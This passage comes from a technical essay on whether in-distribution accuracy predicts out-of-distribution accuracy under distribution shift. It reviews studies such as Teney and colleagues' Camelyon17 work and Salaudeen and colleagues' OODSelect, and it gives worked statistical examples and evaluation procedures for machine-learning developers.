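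On Camelyon17, the pooled plot was a vertical line instead of a rising one because the pretrained networks differed a lot in OOD accuracy but little in ID accuracy. In the close-up plots in Teney and colleagues' supplement, which use a second OOD set, the plotted range of each network's ERM models is about 2 points wide on both axes. But the midpoint of the OOD range is about 80% for one network and about 88% for another, with a standard deviation of roughly 2 points across the ten networks.

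Suppose that within each network, in-distribution and OOD accuracy both have a standard deviation of half a point and lie exactly on a falling line. If the networks also differ in their average OOD accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the covariance stays the same but the variance of OOD accuracy becomes 17 times larger. Across all networks, R is then −0.24 instead of −1, and R² is 0.06, so most people looking at a plot of the results would report no trend.

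Wenzel and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each pair of datasets and averaged the results, because plotting an easy pair and a hard pair together would suggest a clear trend even if neither pair had one. The same argument applies to the architectures and settings within a pair, which they did pool.

### Keeping only the models with the best ID scores

Researchers can also miss a trade-off because they have already discarded the models that would reveal it. For example, a study might start with four models that follow the formulas above and keep only those with at least 84% ID accuracy.

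| Model | Core skill c | Reliance w | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 | 80% | 80% | no |
| B | 80% | 0.3 | 84.5% | 57.5% | yes |
| C | 83% | 0.1 | 84.5% | 75.5% | yes |
| D | 84.5% | 0 | 84.5% | 84.5% | yes |

The three remaining models have the same ID accuracy, so they form a vertical line. Their OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy minus 0.90w, so it varies a great deal, but the plot shows no relationship between that variation and ID accuracy. Comparing A with B, which have the same core skill, would have shown the trade-off, but the cut removes A. Model A is also more accurate on OOD data than two of the three remaining models.

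Teney and colleagues give the Spawrious benchmark as an example of this mistake. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built it from about 152,000 images of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery. They generated the images with a text-to-image model and used a captioning model to remove those without a visible dog. In the easiest version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share one background. In the test images, pairs of breeds swap backgrounds, so bulldogs, for instance, appear against the background labradors had in training.

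Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained network with ERM and five other methods. They used ID validation to choose the learning rate and weight decay from 20 random trials of ERM, and ran ten more trials for each other method's own settings. All six methods reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy. Their OOD accuracy, averaged over six versions of the benchmark, ranged from 60.6% for IRM to 71.9% for the best method. They concluded that there was "no correlation between in- and out-of-distribution environment performance".

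Teney and colleagues call this statement factually correct but misleading, because the design could not have produced any other observation. The criticism is fair, because ID accuracy barely varies when every model scores between 98% and 99%, which leaves almost nothing for OOD accuracy to correlate with. In the easiest version, a classifier that used only the background would get about 94% on ID data (92% from the breed-specific backgrounds, plus a quarter of the rest by guessing). All the models in the comparison had therefore learned something about the dogs too. Any model that had learned the dogs but scored 95% because it ignored the background was not in the plot.

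Spawrious may not contain a trade-off. Breed may be clear enough in these images for a good network to reach 99% accuracy without using the background. The vertical line would then be the true pattern, and underspecification would be its cause. A plot that included early checkpoints and poorly tuned models could distinguish underspecification from a trade-off.

Selecting models by ID score is a reasonable way to find out which method does best after the shift if developers will tune it by ID validation. Lynch and colleagues' ranking of methods is informative about that narrower question, but using it as evidence about the relation between ID and OOD accuracy is a problem. Teney and colleagues similarly criticize a comparison of image architectures by Angarano and colleagues, who kept only the models with the best ID accuracy and trained every model for the same large number of epochs. Researchers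 can't use such a study to find an architecture or method whose OOD advantage comes with lower ID accuracy.

### Objections to the Camelyon17 experiment

The falling trend among the ERM models covers only about 2 points of ID accuracy, and Teney and colleagues say that seeing it sometimes takes careful inspection. They give no slope or correlation for it. But the trend recurs in nearly all of the ten networks. If it were noise, and each network were equally likely to show a rising or a falling trend, nine or more of the ten would show a falling one only about 1% of the time.

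I find the evidence for the trend convincing, but it matters little in practice among ERM models. On the second OOD set, choosing the wrong epoch lowers accuracy by at most about 2 points, while choosing the wrong pretrained network can lower it by 8. ID accuracy is little help in choosing the network, because the networks' ID accuracies are so similar.

The much wider trend comes from classifiers trained with the diversity penalty, which hardly any developer would use to build a product. In the supplement, Teney and colleagues explain why they preferred it to the methods reviewers had asked about, which are designed to improve OOD accuracy. Those methods could also have produced varied models, but each has its own built-in biases, so the plot would have reflected an arbitrary choice of methods. A general-purpose penalty covers a wider range of models. A later version of the paper adds experiments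 without the penalty.

The reply shows that classifiers with lower ID and higher OOD accuracy exist for this dataset and architecture, and that they can be trained without OOD data. But the number of such classifiers in the plot does not indicate how often ordinary training finds them, because Teney and colleagues tuned the penalty to spread out the ID accuracies. They also applied the penalty only to the last layer, because using it on whole networks takes too much computation, and they say it would be interesting to repeat the experiment on networks trained entirely with it.

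Another complaint was that the paper focused on a single dataset. Teney and colleagues respond that they have since added five more and found inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of them. Their main defence, though, is that one good example is enough, because they claim only that inverse correlations are possible on real data. A claim that ID accuracy can always stand in for OOD accuracy would need evidence from every kind of shift.

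Reviewers pointed out that earlier studies never made such a sweeping claim. The authors replied that the experiments in those studies are sound, but that later work assumes the correlation is positive. Once researchers have used this assumption to discard models, they can no longer check it on the models that remain. The Spawrious comparison is an example of this problem.

Work on other benchmarks also supports some caution about generalizing from Camelyon17. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks for spurious features disagree substantially about methods, and that the best methods on one can do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by the benchmark that most resembles the problem at hand. If rankings of methods transfer this badly, the trend on one dataset, whether falling on tissue slides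 or rising on ImageNet, is weak evidence of the trend on another, such as satellite images.

### How to set up a comparison

A developer with some labelled OOD data can check for a hidden trade-off by organizing the models into groups. A group is a set of models that share an architecture, starting weights and training data, such as all the models fine-tuned from one pretrained network. Then:

1. **Form several groups.** Five to ten pretrained networks or training seeds are enough to tell whether a trend recurs. If the choice is between architectures, include several seeds of each, so that differences between seeds don't pass for differences between architectures.
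2. **Vary reliance within each group.** Save a checkpoint at every epoch, starting with the first, and vary the learning rate, weight penalty and class or group balancing. If the ID accuracies still fall in a narrow band, retrain the last layer with a diversity penalty, which is cheap on frozen features.
3. **Don't filter by ID accuracy.** Keep the models with mediocre ID scores, and don't tune the settings by ID validation before making the plot.
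4. **Hold the tests fixed.** Use the same ID images, the same OOD images and the same metric for every model, since average and worst-group accuracy can show opposite trends.
5. **Plot each group separately.** Give each group its own panel and axis range, and join the checkpoints of one run with a line in the order of training.
6. **Plot the groups together in two ways.** In one plot, subtract each group's average from its points on both axes, which leaves only the variation within groups. In the other, show one point per group, at its average ID and OOD accuracy.

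Three invented networks with three checkpoints each show why both combined plots are needed.

| Network | Early checkpoint (ID / OOD) | Middle checkpoint (ID / OOD) | Late checkpoint (ID / OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% / 74% | 96% / 73% | 97% / 72% |
| 2 | 96% / 80% | 97% / 79% | 98% / 78% |
| 3 | 97% / 86% | 98% / 85% | 99% / 84% |

Within each network, R is −1. Across the three network averages it is +1, and over all nine checkpoints it is 0.58. ID validation picks the late checkpoint of network 3, which is the right network but its worst checkpoint, 2 points less accurate on OOD data than the early one. A single plot of all nine checkpoints would suggest that ID validation works fairly well. In this example it does, because OOD accuracy depends more on the choice of network than on the choice of checkpoint.

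For groups of equal size, the pooled covariance splits exactly into two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages.

In the table, this is −0.67 + 4 = 3.33 squared percentage points. Reporting both parts shows whether a positive trend comes from the differences between groups alone. A single R within groups can still be misleading if OOD accuracy rises and then falls as ID accuracy increases, as it did for many of the classifiers on Camelyon17. In that case it is better to report the ID accuracy at which OOD accuracy peaks, and how far OOD accuracy drops between that point and the highest ID accuracy.

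The spread of ID accuracy within a group also has to be large enough to measure. At 97% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.17 points. Estimates of the difference between checkpoints tested on the same images are usually more precise than that figure implies, because most images are easy for all the checkpoints or hard for all of them. But if a group's ID scores differ by only a few tenths of a point, the developer should report that the comparison can't detect a trend, rather than that there is no trend.

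Even with well-chosen groups, the vertical axis shows accuracy averaged over all the OOD images. As in-distribution accuracy rises, OOD accuracy can fall on some subsets of these images and rise on the rest, so it is worth repeating the plots for any subset the developer can separate out.

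## Splitting the shifted test set to find hidden reversals

Pooling images can hide a reversal, just as pooling models can. Accuracy on a whole OOD test set is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts, so the trend across models is an average of the trends on those parts. Suppose one model has 10 points higher ID accuracy than another. Its accuracy is 2 points lower on three quarters of the OOD images and 30 points higher on the rest, so its accuracy on the whole OOD set is 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 2 = 6 points higher. If many models followed this pattern, a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy would rise, and a developer would have no reason to suspect that on three quarters of the images, accuracy falls as ID accuracy increases.

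### Images that better models get wrong

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, applied this splitting to single images. They trained the same kind of network many times and tested it at many points during training. For each image, they plotted how often the networks classified it correctly against the networks' accuracy on the whole test set, and called this curve the image's accuracy profile. Some images are easy even for weak networks, and some are too hard for the best ones. For many images the profile rises with overall accuracy, but for others it falls over some range. In one example, an image labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football. Weaker networks give the expected label, but stronger ones detect the ball and give a different label.

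Kaplun and colleagues score each image by adding up all the falls in its profile. An image on which accuracy rises from 20% to 80% and then drops to 50% scores 0.3. They used this score to build a dataset called CIFAR-10-Neg:

1. They started from the test set of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.
2. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, on CIFAR-10, and dropped every image that it misclassified. This was meant to remove ambiguous and mislabelled images.
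3. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored the remaining images.
4. They kept the 100 images with the highest scores in each class.

As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on the 1,000 CIFAR-10-Neg images fell by about 20 points. DenseNet-121, an architecture not used to choose the images, showed the same fall. The trend reversed for pretrained networks. CLIP's result is weak evidence of this, because the filter guarantees that the fully fine-tuned CLIP model scores 100%. But ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet, which were not used to filter the images, also did better on CIFAR-10-Neg as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose.

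CIFAR-10-Neg shows that correctly labelled, natural images can produce an inverse correlation. Kaplun and colleagues picked the most extreme images, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how common such images are. The accuracy range of 60% to 80% is also low for CIFAR-10, so a developer choosing among good networks might never see the effect.

### Groups fixed before training

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, split their test sets into groups that they had defined before training any models. They used six datasets, each with a majority and a minority group. In three of them, including Waterbirds, the groups create a spurious correlation, such as cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In the other three, the minority group is merely rare. For each dataset they trained 500 models with ERM, varying the architecture, training length and other settings.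 The majority group typically made up 90% of the ID data and half of the OOD data. As with the balanced average on Waterbirds, OOD accuracy then keeps rising with ID accuracy as long as the minority group loses less than the majority gains, so the usual plot can hide the minority group's loss.

Liang and colleagues plotted minority against majority accuracy and found that the models lay close to a single curve, which they call a "moon shape". In the datasets with a spurious correlation, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose along one part of the curve, and both rose along the other. These curves stayed bent on the probit scale, while the curves for datasets without a spurious correlation straightened into the familiar rising line.

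A controlled experiment supports the view that the spurious correlation causes the bend. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 images of birds, cars, horses and planes, and the task was to separate things found in the air from things found on land. The spurious feature was whether the image showed a vehicle or an animal. They kept the size of each class and the numbers of vehicles and animals fixed, and changed only how strongly the class was linked to the spurious feature. The curve bent more as the link got stronger. They also tried IRM, group DRO and a related method, on only one dataset, and the models trained with these methods lay on similar curves.

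The curve also undermines a way of estimating OOD accuracy without labels. In 2022, Baek and colleagues proposed measuring how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled OOD data, because agreement often follows the same line as accuracy. Liang and colleagues found that this estimate was too high on the datasets with a spurious correlation. Models that rely on the same background make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes raise agreement just as shared correct answers do.

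### Searching for a subset with OODSelect

Most datasets don't record the groups that matter, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025) search for them with a method called OODSelect, which uses only the models' right and wrong answers. It starts with a matrix that has one row per model and one column per OOD example. An entry is 1 if the model classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise. A small invented matrix shows what the search looks for.

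| Model | ID accuracy | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Ex. 6 | All six | Ex. 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 100% |
| B | 85% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| D | 95% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 0% |

On raw accuracies, R is 0.94 over all six examples and −0.95 over the first two. With six examples, anyone can try every pair. With more than 100,000 examples, the number of possible subsets is far too large, so OODSelect gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

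R(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy weighted by s) + λ × (S − Σ s_j)².

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. S is the target number of examples in the subset, and the second term penalizes deviations from it. The weights tend to end up near 0 or 1, so the result is effectively a list of examples. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the search for many values of S. Because the objective has many local minima, a search can miss subsets with a lower R.

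A search over so many examples would find a negative correlation by luck if it were tested on the same models that guided it, because it would collect images that models with high ID accuracy happened to get wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models at random, using 60% to choose the subset, 20% to tune the search and the last 20% to measure R. If accuracy on every example rose with ID accuracy, apart from random variation, no subset could show a strong negative correlation on the last group. A clear negative R there means that some examples have falling profiles like those Kaplun and colleagues found.

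### What the search found

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, with and without pretrained weights. The image models ranged from VGG to Vision Transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. They treated a correlation as weak if R was between −0.3 and 0.3, and reported the largest subset with an R of −0.3 or below.

| OOD data | Models | OOD examples | R, all examples | Largest subset | Its share | R on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
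|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
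| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray models learned from four public collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormal finding, and the OOD images came from a fifth. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and its OOD comments differ in which demographic groups they mention. VLCS and PACS are object recognition tasks. The OOD data are photographs from another collection for VLCS and sketches for PACS. In Terra Incognita, the OOD images come from a wildlife camera at a location that supplied no training images.

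On the chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues report an R of 0.86 for the full set. For the 55,000-image subset, they report −0.60 in the main text but −0.46 in the appendix, which is the source of the table above. Either way, the negative correlation weakens quickly as the subset grows, from −0.99 for 30,000 images to −0.83 for 50,000 and −0.02 for 60,000. For CivilComments, the next size they tried after 25,000 was 50,000, where R was 0.98, so the sign changes somewhere between the two.

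In PACS, the subset has only 250 images, and its R of −0.30 has a reported error of 0.17. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that a subset like this may not be informative. Because the search can find almost nothing in some datasets, the larger subsets it finds in others are more interesting than they would be if it always succeeded.

### The controls

Random subsets gave strongly positive correlations, and those with at least a few thousand images came close to the value for the full set. For the chest X-rays, a random subset of 55,000 images gave a correlation of 0.84. So taking a smaller sample does not by itself reverse the correlation.

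Pearson's R can be negative because of a few models with extreme accuracies, so the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is a check on outliers. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that their findings are unchanged under the rank correlation. This is true for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but on hospital 5 and PACS the rank correlation is positive for the subsets in the table. On hospital 5, it is positive for nearly every subset of 20,000 images or more. The largest subset with a rank correlation of −0.3 or below has 15,000 images, about 10% of the set, compared with 41% for Pearson's R. For PACS, the largest such subset has 20 images. A developer who ranks models by ID accuracy cares about their order, so the rank correlation is more relevant than Pearson's R.

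Similar architectures might also share quirks, so a subset chosen using some ResNets would naturally cause errors in other ResNets. To test this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with some architecture families and measured R on others. They show one example, the chest X-rays, where the reversal is strongest. The correlations there changed in strength but stayed negative.

They also tried selecting the OOD images farthest from the ID images in CLIP's feature space. These subsets often had positive correlations, such as 0.52 for ten images from PACS, and never reproduced the strong negative ones. Models with higher ID accuracy can still do better on images that look very unlike the training data, so distance from that data doesn't identify reversals.

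Finally, they ran vision-language models on the same data without any training on the task ("zero-shot"). Accuracy on the subsets that OODSelect had chosen rose with ID accuracy in all five cases they list, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness to spurious features. The vision-language models had no explicit training on either set, so both sets may be OOD for them. Or both may have been in their pretraining data, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, "ID accuracy" means something different for these models than for the others.

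### Could wrong labels explain the subsets?

Kaplun and colleagues filtered their images because wrong labels produce a falling line even without a spurious feature. In a two-class task, a model that identifies the true class with probability a matches a wrong label with probability 1 − a, so better models score lower on mislabelled examples. On the probit scale the score is Φ⁻¹(1 − a) = −Φ⁻¹(a), so the models lie exactly on a line with slope −1. With K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the score is (1 − a)/(K − 1), which also falls as a rises.

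At first sight, label errors can't account for subsets as large as those in the table. Suppose that a share m of a subset has wrong labels and that a model is equally accurate about the true class on all of it. Its measured accuracy is

(1 − m) × a + m × (1 − a) = m + (1 − 2m) × a,

which falls as a rises only if more than half of the labels are wrong. For the 55,000 chest X-rays, that would mean more than 27,500 wrong labels, or over 38% of the whole OOD set. That is hard to believe.

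The calculation fails if some images are easy for every model. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 OOD images, 50 are mislabelled, and one model identifies the true class of 80% of those 50 while another identifies 90%.

| Images | Number | Model A scores | Model B scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, easy for every model | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Right label, harder | 250 | 75 | 175 |
| Wrong label | 50 | 10 | 5 |
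| All images | 1,000 | 785 (78.5%) | 880 (88.0%) |
| Easy and mislabelled images together | 750 | 710 (94.7%) | 705 (94.0%) |

Model B is better on the whole set and worse on a subset that contains 75% of it. In a population of models that range evenly from A to B, R on that subset would be about −1, although only 5% of the labels are wrong and the accuracies differ by less than a point. OODSelect's objective favors such subsets. Its penalty requires S images, and after it has selected the images on which better models do worse, the best remaining additions are images that all models get right or all get wrong. These add the same number of correct answers to every model's total, so they leave the correlation on raw accuracies unchanged.

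The same padding would occur around images with a true spurious feature. The size of a subset is therefore a poor measure of how many images the reversal affects, and R is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost. The slope, in points of OOD accuracy lost per point of ID accuracy gained, would be more useful to a developer than either.

Salaudeen and colleagues use another control to argue that they have not mistaken general difficulty, such as uniform label noise, for spurious features. They selected the examples that the most models misclassified and found that R was near zero, whereas it was clearly negative on OODSelect's subsets. Using this control to rule out label errors has three problems.

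The first is that many of the control's values are exactly 0.00, including those for all chest X-ray subsets of up to 1,000 images and all CivilComments subsets of up to 5,000. This is probably because every model gets all of these examples wrong, so OOD accuracy doesn't vary and can't correlate with anything. In these cases, the control can't detect label errors.

Larger control subsets contain both mislabelled examples and examples that are hard but correctly labelled. Better models do worse on the mislabelled examples and better on the hard ones, so the two trends can cancel and leave R near zero even if many labels are wrong.

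Finally, the control sometimes gives a clearly negative correlation. R is −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified chest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 most misclassified images from hospital 5. For 2,500 images from that hospital, the rank correlation is −0.74. Label errors would produce roughly this result, because mislabelled images that most models classify correctly would be counted among the most misclassified. Spurious features could also produce it, and the control doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

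Two other results limit how much label errors can explain, because they rule out a subset that is mostly mislabelled. All the models score above chance on the two-class Camelyon17 subsets, but accurate models would score below chance if most labels in a subset were wrong. The trend for vision-language models also rises, but it should fall if most labels in a subset are wrong. Neither result rules out a padded subset, in which a small share of wrong labels sets the direction of the trend for the trained models.

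A difference in labelling practice could also be responsible. If doctors at the OOD hospital record mild changes that doctors at the ID hospitals ignore, a model that learns the ID hospitals' practice more exactly will match the OOD labels less often. ID accuracy would then mislead a developer who needs to match the OOD hospital's labels, even though the model uses no spurious feature.

To test whether label errors are the cause in a particular dataset, experts could label random samples of the selected images and of the rest without seeing the recorded labels. If the recorded labels have similarly low error rates in both samples, this explanation is unlikely. Filtering with a strong independent model, as Kaplun and colleagues did, takes less work, but it also removes correctly labelled images that are hard for this model.

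### Which patients, and which deployment?

OODSelect returns a list of images, and a developer needs to know what they have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues used clinical records to compare the selected chest X-rays with the full OOD set. The share with "no finding" was almost the same (39% of the selected images against 38% of the full set), but the share with a pleural condition recorded as "Pleural Other" was higher among the selected images (68% against 61%). They also found significant differences in sex, race and the presence of support devices. They conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest).

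A difference of 7 points in prevalence is weak evidence for that conclusion. With tens of thousands of images, small differences can easily be statistically significant, and a subset can contain more pleural patients even if the drop in accuracy occurs on other patients. Plotting each model's accuracy on pleural patients alone against its ID accuracy would test the conclusion directly.

For Terra Incognita, Salaudeen and colleagues contrast centred bobcats in daylight, which the search left out, with hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, which it selected. Night-time pictures are a plausible source of a reversal that a developer could check for. The researchers also asked language and vision models to describe the selected images in several datasets. One description for VLCS, a collection of pictures of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues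 say that these descriptions are not consistent or robust, but they find that selected subsets of different sizes overlap much more than random ones would. This is evidence that the search is stable, but two searches with the same objective, models and images should agree even if the images share no recognizable property.

R is measured with models that the search did not use, but on the same images that the search selected. If the search chose 55,000 of 71,433 chest X-rays, we can't directly infer anything about the next 10,000 patients at that hospital, because no rule assigns a new patient to the subset. The selection also depends on the true labels, which a deployed model doesn't have. A deployment would resemble the subset only if it received patients like the 55,000 and almost none like the other 16,433, and nobody can judge how likely that is without a description of the two groups.

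In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes the stronger claim that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range matches the shares in the study, but those are shares of data on which R is −0.3 or below. The best ID model can still be average, or even good, on a subset where R is −0.3. A model with the lowest accuracy on a subset may also give the right answer for nearly everyone in it, as model B did on 750 images in the example with wrong labels. The lower end of the range comes from PACS, where the rank correlation is positive.

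The claim that aggregation produces the positive correlation also needs qualifying. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the NeurIPS proceedings abstract that the correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation, but in another version of the paper they write that it "is often" one. If a deployment resembles the full OOD set, the positive correlation is not an artifact. ID accuracy ranks the models well by average performance there, so a developer who cares only about the average can use it.

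Salaudeen and colleagues answer a related objection, that a correlation which holds in aggregate isn't spurious. They argue that associations such as the one between gender and occupation exist in much of the real world, so they can appear in both the training data and a broadly collected OOD set. A model that relies on them then scores well on both but still fails on people who don't fit the pattern. This is a good reason to check accuracy on subsets as well as the average, and it doesn't depend on the particular subsets that OODSelect returns.

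The search result is useful as an estimate of the worst case. A deployment may not resemble the chosen subset, but if it draws on the same images in a different mix, its R is unlikely to be much lower than that of a subset chosen to minimize R. If a thorough search finds only a few hundred images with a negative correlation, as in PACS, a developer has some assurance that no ordinary change in the mix would reverse the ranking. This assurance is incomplete because the search can miss subsets and a new deployment may contain kinds of images that the OOD set lacks.

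Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that future work use the large subsets as evaluation targets in their own right. One risk is that these subsets consist of images that a particular population of models gets wrong in a particular way. A model that differs from that population will tend to score better on them simply because its mistakes weren't used to select the images. A similar bias gave CLIP its perfect score on CIFAR-10-Neg. A method that improves accuracy on such a subset should therefore also improve it on groups defined without looking at any model's answers.

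A developer with labelled OOD data can combine both approaches:

1. **Start with recorded attributes.** Split the OOD data by hospital, scanner, patient group, camera or time of day, and plot each part against ID accuracy.
2. **Search afterwards.** Run OODSelect to suggest groups that the records miss. It needs hundreds of models, and Salaudeen and colleagues used between 106 and 350 GPU hours for each dataset.
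3. **Check the labels.** Have experts relabel samples from inside and outside the selected subset.
4. **Turn the subset into a rule.** Write down what distinguishes the selected images, such as "infrared", and apply the rule to OOD images that the search never used.
5. **Report the loss in points.** Give the slope and the accuracy of the best ID model on the subset, as well as R and the rank correlation.

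The fourth step also guards against chance. Someone who splits the data by 20 attributes that have no effect on the trend will find, on average, one part where the trend differs at the usual 5% significance level. A fall that appears again on new images, under a rule fixed in advance, is much less likely to be due to chance.

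## How often the reversal appears on natural shifts

A search for the worst subset of a test set shows how badly ID accuracy could mislead a developer. To judge how often it does, we need results on complete OOD test sets, from shifts that nobody designed to cause a reversal. Published results differ widely. Wenzel and colleagues found no downward trend in OOD accuracy as ID accuracy rose in any of their 172 pairs of datasets, while Teney and colleagues found at least a partial one on most of the datasets they tried.

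### Four natural datasets besides Camelyon17

Teney and colleagues picked five more datasets from the literature on OOD generalization, without knowing beforehand which patterns they would show, and found an inverse pattern on four. One of the four is Waterbirds, whose shift is artificial. The other datasets have natural shifts, and the procedure was much the same as on Waterbirds. They left out the diversity penalty, so these are models that a developer might train.

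The clearest natural case is WildTime-arXiv, where a classifier assigns a preprint to one of 172 subject categories from its abstract. The ID and OOD abstracts come from different periods. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and found a clear trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, both across epochs of the same run and across training methods.

They don't say which feature causes the reversal. One candidate is the frequency of each category. Take abstracts whose text fits two categories equally well, and suppose that 80% of them belong to category A in the ID period but only 30% in the OOD period. A model that has learned the old frequencies always answers A, so it is right on 80% of these abstracts in the ID period and 30% in the OOD period. A model that guesses evenly between the two categories is right on 50% in both periods. Relying on the old frequencies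 therefore raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, as relying on a spurious feature does. This could also explain the differences between the five training methods, since two of them act on class frequencies. If the explanation is right, a developer could recover much of the lost accuracy by adjusting the model's outputs to the new frequencies, without changing how the model processes the text.

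On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments, Teney and colleagues got different results from two training methods, with the same data and the same shift. They measured OOD performance as worst-group accuracy, where a group combines a label with a topic such as a religion or gender. When they fine-tuned all of BERT-tiny, ID and OOD performance usually peaked at different epochs and then declined. When they froze it and trained only a linear classifier on its features (a linear probe), the model with the best ID score was almost the same as the one with the best OOD score.

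WildTime-Yearbook consists of school yearbook portraits that a small image network labels male or female, again with ID and OOD data from different periods. ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, but a small trade-off appeared among the most accurate models. This pattern held for both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst five-year period. Teney and colleagues consider the trade-off relevant because developers choose among the best models.

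A correlation over all the models would barely show such a trade-off. Suppose that ID accuracies are spread evenly between 60% and 95%, and that OOD accuracy is 10 points lower than ID accuracy until ID accuracy reaches 90%, then falls one point for each additional point of ID accuracy. R across all the models is 0.98, but the model with the highest ID accuracy has 75% OOD accuracy, 5 points below the highest OOD accuracy of any model. Above 90% ID accuracy, the OOD ranking is the exact reverse of the ID ranking.

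The exception was WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission, where the task is to predict from a patient's diagnosis and treatment codes whether the patient will soon return to hospital. Teney and colleagues trained models with ERM, with full class balancing and with a milder form of balancing. Full balancing gave the best models and clearly beat ERM on both ID and OOD data, so ID validation would have selected the right method. Selecting by OOD performance would have improved the results only marginally.

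"Four out of five" therefore overstates the trade-off on natural shifts. Of the four natural datasets, one has a clear trade-off, one has it only under fine-tuning, one has a small trade-off among the best models and one has practically none.

### Cases in earlier papers

Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns in earlier work that the original researchers had not emphasized. The best example is natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports that negation words are strongly correlated with contradiction in MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, so a classifier can gain ID accuracy by looking for words like "not" instead of comparing the sentences. Teney and colleagues found a clear inverse pattern on three natural language inference benchmarks in a 2022 comparison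 by Gokhale and colleagues. In the same comparison, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

Other examples are less direct. Xie and colleagues discuss inverse cases on a dataset of celebrity faces, but within an overall rising trend. Ramé and colleagues published bell-shaped plots, with OOD performance highest at an intermediate ID performance. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, with different random seeds and obtained similar ID accuracies but widely varying accuracy on the HANS test set. This result appears in the same list, although it shows the vertical pattern of underspecification rather than an inverse correlation. The list also includes the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on adversarial examples, which are not a natural shift because an attacker changes each input to cause an error.

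Teney and colleagues were looking for counterexamples, so we can't infer from the number they list how many cases they passed over in which in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose together. A study by Naganuma and colleagues is more useful for estimating frequency, as it varied training settings more widely than earlier work on OOD benchmarks. According to Teney and colleagues, that study found a broader range of relations than the usual linear trend.

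### The audit of standard benchmarks

In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two collections that researchers commonly use to compare training methods under distribution shift. All but a few of the datasets showed accuracy on the line.

The same group's OODSelect study found strongly positive correlations on all seven whole test sets, which came from these two collections and from chest X-rays. The study used the standard split for each dataset. For PACS, the group trained models on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on sketches. Testing on a different style gives three other splits, and a high correlation on sketches doesn't guarantee a high one on those.

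Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that most of these benchmarks are misspecified, by which they mean that the shift does not penalize models for using spurious features. Salaudeen goes further in the Stanford HAI article, saying that benchmarks with accuracy on the line don't contain spurious correlations that models should ignore. His own group's later search weakens that claim. Inside test sets with a strongly positive overall correlation, they found large subsets where out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. The audit supports a narrower conclusion, that average accuracy on most of these test sets can't distinguish a model that relies on spurious features from one that doesn't.

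The HAI article also describes a case where relying on a spurious feature would be dangerous. In a set of lung images from a 2019 study, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model learned to rely on the tube, but the untreated patients who need the diagnosis don't have one.

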